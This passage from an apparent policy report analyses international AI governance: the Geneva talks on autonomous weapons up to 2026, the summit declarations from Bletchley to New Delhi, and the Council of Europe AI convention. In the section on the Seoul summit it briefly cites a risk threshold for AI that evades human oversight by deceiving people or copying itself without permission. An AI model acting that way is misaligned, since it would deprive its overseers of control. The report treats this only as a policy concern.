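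Survey experiments also leave out much of politics. In a real dispute, the opposition might accuse the president of breaking a promise while the president's party blamed the other country. Many voters would never hear of the issue. Tomz's result is good evidence that people dislike broken promises when somebody points them out, but it doesn't show how many votes a president would lose by breaking an AI treaty.

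### Support for autonomous weapons

Ordinary polls tend to find opposition to autonomous weapons, but they often don't mention what rivals are doing. Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans that added this context. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. It also rose when the weapons would protect American troops.

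Some campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war, because most people oppose them. Horowitz's findings weaken that argument, since the opposition depends partly on circumstances. They also suggest that public support for a ban could be fragile if a major military power stayed outside it. Support could be more stable if rivals joined, because their restraint would remove one of the public's reasons for wanting the weapons.

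Some evidence suggests that law itself influences opinion. In *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), Wallace found that Americans were less supportive of torture when they learned of legal commitments against it. Torture carries a strong moral stigma, so the effect may differ for autonomous weapons. A closer test would describe the same limit on these weapons to all respondents, calling it a treaty for half and a declaration for the other half. Some respondents in each half would then be told that a rival had broken it.

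### From players to governments

The comparisons within these experiments are more likely to apply to governments than the exact numbers are. A government that thinks its own restraint will make no difference has the same reason to free-ride as a student in Magdeburg. But the experiments don't imply that a treaty with ten parties will fail 100 per cent of the time if the danger is uncertain.

Some features of the laboratory probably make cooperation look too easy. In Hurlstone and colleagues' repeated games, after every round everyone saw what each player had contributed. Violations of an AI agreement could stay hidden for much longer. The experimenter also enforced the rules, so nobody could refuse to pay for a chip or dispute the final count.

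Other features of the experiments make cooperation look too hard. Governments negotiate for years, have experts and can offer one another compensation. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which rich and poor players had to reach a known threshold together. Non-binding pledges greatly increased their success, because the rich players could signal that they would contribute more and the poor players were willing to believe them. The United States and China also differ in what they can give up, and negotiation lets them propose unequal contributions that a simple rule would leave out.

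Ostrom's evidence extends beyond students. She cites a comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. After accounting for differences in surroundings, it found that systems governed by farmers were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more crops than those run by the government. The farmers could write their own rules, appoint monitors and punish people who took too much. They had much more at stake than €15, and they expected to keep farming beside the same neighbours.

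Like these farmers, states have no higher authority that can overrule their agreements. But Ostrom also found that groups are more likely to govern themselves when they trust one another and have reliable, easy-to-obtain indicators of the state of the resource. Farmers can see the water level in a canal, but officials in Washington and Beijing have no comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control, or how far the other side has got in building one.

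## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, longer than they have discussed any other danger from AI. Their drafts, votes and speeches are evidence of how states behave when asked to turn a concern into law. After thirteen years they have a working definition, some shared principles and an instruction to write an "instrument" by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be binding.

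### From discussion to drafting

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called on states to suspend work on weapons that could kill without a human decision. That November the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss these weapons. Diplomats and specialists met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group, which first met in 2017, is open to every party and decides by consensus, as the convention's parties do.

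In 2019 the expert group agreed on 11 guiding principles, none of which required a state to give up a weapon. The group affirmed that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the December 2021 review conference, which the CCW's parties hold about every five years, would agree a mandate to negotiate one. The United States wanted a voluntary code of conduct instead, and Russia and India also resisted new law. The conference only renewed the expert group's work. *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022) reproduces the mandate agreed at the conference, and a United Nations document (2025) reproduces the next one, from 2023.

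| Mandate | What the expert group had to do | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Open |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Open |

The task has become more definite each time, and the legal form has stayed open throughout.

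The 2023 mandate included the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which let states that wanted a treaty treat the work as preparation for one, while opponents could take part without conceding anything. Norway later pointed out that the parties had asked for elements "of an instrument", which implied that someone would eventually write one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, assembled a "rolling text" from states' proposals in 2024 and kept revising it. By the end of 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", though no part was final until the whole text was agreed. The group had 10 days of formal meetings a year, plus informal consultations. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2025 took 31 minutes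 and that delegations skipped the general debate.

### Which weapons the words would cover

A rule applies only to the weapons that meet its definition, so much of the argument in Geneva has been about single words.

The expert group's full title includes the word "lethal". If "lethal" meant "designed to kill people", a rule on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover a munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, because that weapon is designed to destroy equipment, even if it also kills the radar's crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, avoids the word. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

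In den Bosch dealt with most of this problem on 4 September 2026, when he read an interpretation of the draft definition into the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on the system's purpose or primary function. The radar-hunting munition would therefore meet the definition.

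Another difficulty was the word "identify" in the rolling text of December 2025, which covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" on their own. The word had been removed from an earlier version, but the chair's team had restored it by the time of the consultation described in Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Including "identify" narrows the definition if a weapon has to perform all three tasks, because an army could keep a weapon outside the definition by having a person identify the target.

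The second sentence of the final definition, in paragraph 25 of the expert group's report, covers weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch said this meant a group that the people planning the attack had identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they gave the system only a category and left it to work out which objects belonged, the weapon would still count as autonomous. The examples below apply his reading.

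| Weapon and order | Red Cross definition | September 2026 definition, as the chair read it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone strikes one tank that a soldier has picked out on a screen | Not covered | Not covered |
| Several drones choose among the tanks of a formation that officers have identified | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Drones search a valley for anything that looks like a tank | Covered | Covered |
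| A munition circles until it detects any enemy radar | Covered | Covered |

The formation is the difficult case, because a government could stretch the idea by identifying a very large group, or by identifying it many hours before the attack. Ireland and Colombia want to keep the chair's interpretation beside the text, probably for this reason. Türkiye has stated on record that the definition is only descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings.

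China proposed a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons in 2018. It covered a weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition could be legally binding and still require states to change almost nothing.

The definition of "human control" determines how much a state must do with a weapon that the rules cover. In the strictest form, a person approves each strike, so the weapon is no longer autonomous. In a looser form, a person sets the type of target, the area and the time limit, and the machine selects and attacks targets within those limits. In March 2026 the rolling text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The September report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure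 compliance with the law. Russia accepts the need for human control but thinks each state should decide its form and methods. Türkiye does not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct control. Two armies could therefore use very different weapons and both claim to meet the requirement.

### What the September 2026 report lost

The expert group's last session began on 31 August with a draft that In den Bosch had circulated in July. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new proposal for paragraph 25 on the first day and a revised draft of the whole report on 3 September. The group adopted the final version the next night. The chair dates the adoption to 4 September and observers to the early hours of 5 September, because he had proposed to "stop the clock", a custom that lets diplomats work past a deadline without officially missing it.

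Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. The group campaigns for a treaty, but several governments described the same losses a week later at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The main source for their statements is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial speech-recognition transcript.

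| Subject | What the September report did with it |
|---|---|
| Human role | Kept a requirement of control and human judgment, with some measures to give effect to it |
| Responsibility | Kept the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine |
| Bias | Kept a call to reduce it |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Removed |
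| Legal review of a weapon after it has been modified | Removed |
| Human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets | Removed |
| Design and development | Removed references to them |
| Prohibitions | Weakened, according to Brazil |

Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The *Washington Post*, citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, identified them as the United States and Russia. The Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026) summarised its findings in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. In a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no campaigners present, American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards, including human review of targets chosen by an AI system. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations struggled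 to keep up with the edits. The rewriting took place over the final 15 hours, according to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

Some of the deleted language resembled requirements in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration issued in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published one by late September. American diplomats were therefore negotiating over safeguards that their own government was reconsidering. The safeguards were probably workable for the United States, which had had similar ones in its own policy for three years. The administration may have wanted to keep its options open, or its lawyers may have accepted the wording as national policy but not as an international standard.

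The report was still more than the group had ever agreed. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", and the American delegate singled out the definition, which had "long eluded" the group. Germany said that after a few nights' rest it considered the text excellent, given how many ways the process could have gone wrong. The Red Cross regretted that the report mostly restated general principles and gave weapons developers little practical guidance, but thought it was a sufficient basis for a treaty.

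States also disagreed about the meaning and purpose of the text they had adopted by consensus. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must", which appears in at least six paragraphs, refers only to each state's existing obligations. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Brazil considered the same text "a firm foundation for future negotiations".

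### Counting the supporters

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, always by large majorities.

| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes in committee, the stage before the full Assembly votes. The count comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

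The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while opposing a binding treaty. It could do both because the first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and the second arranged consultations. The 2025 resolution encouraged the CCW's parties to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. The United States reversed its vote that year, but President Trump had also taken office by then, so the reversal could be due to the new text, the new government or both. The total in favour fell by only two, which suggests that most states did not find the 2025 text much harder to accept.

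Far fewer states have asked for a treaty in Geneva, and published counts of them differ widely.

| Number of states | What they had done | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Joined a statement, read by Brazil, calling for negotiations | September 2026, UN transcript |
| Over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties | Said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text | August 2026, Stop Killer Robots |
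| 76, of which 70 were CCW parties | Supported moving to negotiations | September 2026, Human Rights Watch |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one | November 2026, Stop Killer Robots |
| More than 100 | Pushed for a new law | November 2026, the *Guardian* |

The lowest figure covers only the states that put their names to one text. Algeria made a similar statement on behalf of the CCW's African parties, and adding such groups brings the total above 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted states that were ready to negotiate, which is a weaker condition than insisting on a treaty. Norway, for example, wanted a mandate that allowed for both binding rules and guidelines.

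The figure of 98 states is the least clear. The coalition's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, implies that all of them wanted one. Jurist, a legal news service, says they supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A state open to negotiating may still oppose every draft. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the *Guardian*'s figure, which is for states that had been pushing for new law.

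Another reason for the differences is that about a third of the UN's members do not belong to the CCW. They can vote in New York and join statements, but they cannot take part in a CCW decision. The most useful measure of support within the CCW is therefore the 70 parties that supported negotiations in September, or 55 per cent of its 128 parties. If the conference had been able to vote and every party had taken part, a simple majority would have required 65 votes, and the two-thirds majority that the Vienna Convention sets as its default for conferences would have required 86. Supporters had a simple majority in September and may have been close to two-thirds by November.

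### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. States were considering two proposals for a binding protocol. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate one within a year, and about a dozen states supported that deadline. A clear majority backed the other proposal, which set a deadline of 2028.

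*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of what he describes took place in private.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". New rules would come only "where necessary". |
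| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

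The conference ended just before five in the morning. News reports support Løvold's account of the result, though not of every step. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties will decide its form only after that.

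The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate", which campaigners concentrated on. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, whereas an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a manual. "Elaborate" has led to binding law before. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. That mandate, however, specified that the product would be a convention.

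Russia objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Without that phrase, the expert group could fulfil its mandate by writing a guide to existing law.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could view it pessimistically. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, also defended it. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting the issue off for another two years.

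These judgements differ mainly because people compare the result with different things. The result is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements, but it falls well short of what most parties wanted on Monday. The conference could also have ended with nothing, since the expert group's mandate was expiring.

### The reasons states give

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, or at least that states should work out what it requires before adding to it. International humanitarian law already obliges commanders, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians and to take precautions. Using an autonomous weapon where it can't meet these requirements is therefore already illegal, and a special ban might deprive armies of a weapon that can meet them and is more accurate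 than a tired soldier. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

The American delegate argued on more procedural grounds that the group needed a mandate of several years, more sessions and technical subgroups, because it had run out of time to discuss how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

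Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. The Red Cross argues that a commander who launches a weapon that chooses its own targets may not know whom or what it will strike, and so may be unable to make the judgements the law requires. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. It also says autonomous weapons are already spreading, although activists say, according to the Associated Press, that armed drones have so far attacked on their own only in select instances.

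Existing law covers these weapons, and almost no government in Geneva disputes this, but the law may not be precise enough. If it clearly required a weapon to be predictable, stating this should have been uncontroversial, and if it clearly did not, the Red Cross would have a good argument for a new rule. The United States asked for more time to clarify the law, which implies that the law is unclear. A government could still prefer general standards to specific ones, since a precise rule may be out of date in five years. India made roughly this argument, asking for norms that could keep pace with technology and would not stigmatise it or impede legitimate research.

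Several influential states avoided both positions:

- Britain praised the September report and wanted a new mandate with "broad support" that kept legal, military and technical experts involved. It did not ask for a treaty.
- France said that the mandate could be one for negotiations, but that it would work with others towards whatever could win consensus.
- Germany wanted work towards "a meaningful instrument" and did not specify its legal form.
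- China supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which any objector could prevent.

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore wrote a joint paper setting out the options. Singapore called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but said a premature one would not meet that standard, because it would hardly be effective without the states that have the most capable weapons. This objection is more serious than the claim that existing law suffices, because someone who wants strict rules could agree with it.

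The states that wanted a treaty were tired of discussion. Austria said that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing, and Brazil said it would be unacceptable. Panama suggested that if the group was going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days. The Red Cross delegate used twelve expressions, beginning with "finished, concluded, finalised and done", to tell the meeting that the old mandate was over.

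### What the record reveals about motives

Negotiating records are better evidence of what governments will accept than of their reasons. Diplomats speak on instructions, and a state that simply wants to keep its weapons has an incentive to talk about legal precision. Russia's position may reflect confidence in existing law, its use of drones in Ukraine, hostility to the countries proposing the treaty or a wish to trade its consent for something else, and its diplomats would say much the same thing in each case.

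Successive drafts are more informative than speeches because each concession tests an objection. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text no longer said that the instrument would be legally binding. That should have satisfied Russia if this was its only objection, but Løvold reports that it continued to object to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Either Russia opposed any process that pointed towards limits, even voluntary ones, or it expected a non-binding text to become binding later. Delegates also said that the Russian ambassador lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, but it is also a useful position in a negotiation, because other delegates cannot argue with officials who are not in the room.

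The evidence about the United States in November is thinner. Løvold blames both countries equally in his headline, and Jurist also names both, but in Løvold's account of the final hours, Russia is the one that rejects each draft. The United States may have been ready to object too but had no need to, or it may have been willing to accept the two o'clock text. American diplomats had helped weaken the September report, which makes the first possibility more likely but doesn't prove it.

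A veto hides other opponents in the same way. Türkiye had said in September that it did not want the talks to lead to a binding instrument. India wanted the group to go on deliberating, and Israel wanted discussion to continue without prejudging the result. If Russia had given way, one of them might have objected instead. It is also hard to know how many of the treaty's supporters were sincere, because a government that expects Russia to block a treaty can endorse it without expecting to be bound by it. To find out, someone would have to offer these governments a treaty they could join and see how many ratified it.

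### Would a majority have done better?

Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said it had led to "an empty agreement". The rule convincingly explains why the conference issued no mandate to negotiate a treaty, since at least 70 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations and could have approved them under majority voting.

Consensus rules do not have to give every state a veto. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, the meeting's Mexican chair declared a text adopted over Bolivia's objection, saying consensus did not mean unanimity. The CCW's parties let any state's objection block a decision. A Swiss ambassador could have tried the Mexican approach in November, but overruling Russia, and perhaps the United States, would have been much riskier than overruling Bolivia, because they might have left the convention or ignored the outcome.

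The rule also gave Austria, Brazil and Mexico a veto, but they didn't use it to block the weak text at half past three, although Brazil and Ireland had both ruled out another round of discussion in September. A veto is most useful to a state that is content with no agreement. Russia could accept a failed conference, whereas the treaty's supporters would have lost the only forum that includes all the main military powers. The supporters therefore kept making concessions, which Russia had little reason to match.

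Majority voting would have changed that bargain and could have produced a stronger text, but it would not have bound Russia or the United States without their consent. The states with the most advanced weapons could have declined to ratify the text. The consensus rule is therefore a smaller part of the problem if the aim is to restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

Such a treaty might still have done some good. It would have stopped its members from buying the weapons they had banned, and might have stopped their companies from making parts for them. It would have settled a definition of those weapons, which would make it easier to criticise countries that had not joined. Military alliances might have spread its effects further, since an American army that fights beside treaty members has to take account of what they are allowed to do. These benefits are greatest if the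 main danger is that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to dozens of countries, and small if it is a war between great powers.

Even countries that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons might later have left it. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia, which never joined it. The same governments would have to decide whether to give up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them. Horowitz's survey experiments suggest that their voters might not object if they joined a treaty and later left it.

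South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests and capabilities. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one outside the CCW. They disagree about whether a strict rule for willing states is better than a vague one that includes Russia and the United States. The expert group will work on the vague rule for the next two years, and any single party can block it.

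## Government declarations at the AI summits, from Bletchley onwards

The AI summit declarations are vaguer than the agreements reached in Geneva, even though any one state can block a decision in Geneva and none could at the summits. A government that disliked a summit declaration could decline to sign it and let the others go ahead. This suggests that vetoes are not the main reason agreements are weak. Only one of the declarations set a date for governments to produce proposals about the dangers of AI, and that date passed without an agreed result.

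Hosts had their own reason to keep the wording easy to accept, because a long list of signatories makes a summit look successful.

### What governments signed

The UK Government published the Bletchley text. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The Paris text is in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the New Delhi text is in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The number of signatories in Paris comes from *France's AI Action Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS.

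| Text | Who joined | Gravest danger named | Strongest promise | Deadline or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models | "Resolve" to cooperate in identifying, understanding and, "as appropriate", acting on the risks | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None in particular | "Will actively include" outside groups in discussions | A third summit, in France |
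| Seoul statement by ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight | "Resolve" to work on further scientific reports; "plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals on thresholds before the summit in France |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | Damage to the integrity of information | Reaffirm a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | Observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, with no deadline |
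| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | "Will work to foster shared understanding" | None |

Between the first declaration, at Bletchley, and the last, in New Delhi, governments stopped describing the dangers they feared from AI. At Bletchley, they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks. In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of its "potential security aspects remains important". The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley text but never in the New Delhi text, which uses "voluntary" ten times. Governments did not give up any legal duties through this change, because they had never accepted any.

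The declarations gained signatories as their language became weaker. The New Delhi signatories included the United States, China, Britain and Russia, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a slightly higher total of 91 endorsements. This looks like Barrett's choice between a broad, shallow treaty and a narrow, deep one, but the Seoul leaders' declaration doesn't fit the pattern. Its 11 signatories were mostly Western allies who could have agreed on something demanding, yet it was one of the vaguest of the five texts. A small group may be necessary for a strong agreement, but it clearly isn't enough.

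### The thresholds due before Paris

A threshold for severe risk would be a level of capability beyond which an AI system is too dangerous to build or release without safeguards. Governments need a threshold like this before they can write a precise rule, because a duty to prevent "severe risk" means little until somebody defines "severe".

The ministers in Seoul made a reasonable start by singling out AI that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also listed factors that an assessment might consider, such as how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had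 also taken part in Bletchley, are missing from the list of countries that joined.

The promise about thresholds left governments several ways to avoid keeping it. Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Britain co-hosted the meeting, and its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the promise sound firmer by saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals".

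Governments had less than nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits to agree on common risk thresholds for AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, consulted the public on thresholds in the summer of 2024, and AI companies wrote their own under the Seoul commitments. When leaders met in Paris on 10 February 2025, they adopted no common thresholds and set no new date for agreeing any. In September 2026, 28 months after Seoul, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations on thresholds.

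A lack of scientific data probably doesn't fully explain the missed deadline. The ministers did write that they needed more data about some of the risks, but governments that were still interested would probably have extended the deadline, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text does so. The politics had also changed by the Paris summit. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and the French hosts wanted to discuss other topics.

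No government broke its word, because a few meetings would have been enough to honour a plan to collaborate. It is hard to see how such a promise could create audience costs, the political penalties leaders face for breaking public commitments. Where a minister had stated only an ambition, a journalist alleging failure would have had to prove that the minister never held it.

### From safety to investment

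The summits' names broadly reflect a shift in focus from safety towards investment. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. CSIS reports that Britain capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced more than €109 billion of investment. President Macron promoted French nuclear electricity for data centres with the slogan "plug baby, plug". A year later, Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from India's summit at $200 billion.

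The summits' agenda had begun to broaden beyond safety before France hosted one and President Trump returned to office. In Seoul, when President Biden was in office and Britain was a co-host, leaders had already called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Each host also had its own economy to promote. As more developing countries joined, more participants came from countries that build no frontier models and want affordable access to AI. For these governments, a declaration on access to computing may be more useful than one on the risks of models they can't influence. The Week (2026) wrote approvingly that India had "widened the lens" to development.

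Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris Statement, apparently for opposite reasons. The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a better treatment of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. The government's first complaint was reasonable, as the statement contains few practical measures. The second was odd, because a note at the top limits the statement to civilian AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", the first of which Britain had hosted. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to a new American government that had just refused to sign, though there is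 no direct evidence of this.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. CSIS says the country reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President Vance warned the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and criticised European rules on data and online platforms.

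The American administration that had not signed the Paris Statement endorsed the New Delhi text, although both contain passages on sharing AI's benefits and on energy efficiency. Only the Paris Statement supported new UN bodies on AI. The New Delhi text describes nearly every initiative as voluntary and mentions respect for national sovereignty in its preamble. This suggests that the United States objected more to international governance of AI than to talk of inclusion, although a better relationship with the host could also have made a difference.

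### Military AI

The civilian summits left military AI to a separate series of meetings, which has lost support more visibly. The Netherlands started the series, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague in February 2023. The United States used that meeting to launch its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse the declaration make a non-binding promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

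| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by late 2024 | Wrote it | Stayed out |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Joined | Stayed out |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | Stayed out | Stayed out |

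The commitments in the A Coruña document were very modest. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, the document's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. States would share information about how they oversee these systems only "where consistent with national security".

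The fall from 60 to 35 somewhat overstates the loss, because governments can add their names later. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's foreign ministry, lists 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Türkiye. So most of America's main allies were willing to sign without it. But the two countries with the most advanced military AI were among the first supporters, and both had dropped out by the third meeting.

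Refusing to sign such an undemanding text may reveal more about a government's views than signing it, since a government might as well sign a declaration that requires nothing of it, whatever it thinks. One that refuses must see some disadvantage in signing, perhaps because it expects others to turn the principles into law later. Türkiye stated that worry openly in Geneva. The new American administration may also have been distancing itself from a process its predecessor had supported.

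Governments can also change a political commitment with little notice. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence when it revised the text in November. The sentence returned in the Seoul blueprint of 2024, which the United States endorsed. No parliament had to vote on these changes. Defenders of soft law recommend this flexibility, but it also meant that nobody outside a few foreign ministries could be sure from one year to the next what the commitment was.

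### The convention that is binding

One international agreement on AI does create legal obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states separate from the EU, adopted its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. It opened for signature that September, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign.

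Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights are violated, identify and reduce risks, and report to a conference of the parties. They must also assess whether some uses of AI require a moratorium or a ban, though a party that decides against both has still met this binding duty.

The exemptions in Article 3 remove much of what the summits were originally about:

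- Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still covers those activities.
- National defence is outside it altogether.
- Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.
- Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. It can apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.

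Because of the research exemption, lawyers could dispute whether the convention applied if a company lost control of a frontier AI model while training it or using it internally to develop the next one.

Negotiators made the concession on companies largely to keep the United States involved. The United States took part as an observer and wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, while the EU wanted the same rules for companies. Under the compromise, two parties can be equally bound by the convention but place very different duties on the firms in their territory. The concession secured an American signature, but the administration that signed left office a little over four months later. The United States would still have to ratify the convention, and the next administration has shown no enthusiasm for such agreements.

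The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, more than 15 months after it opened for signature, it was still not in force. It also adds few new requirements for EU members, because the EU's own AI Act already regulates companies in more detail.

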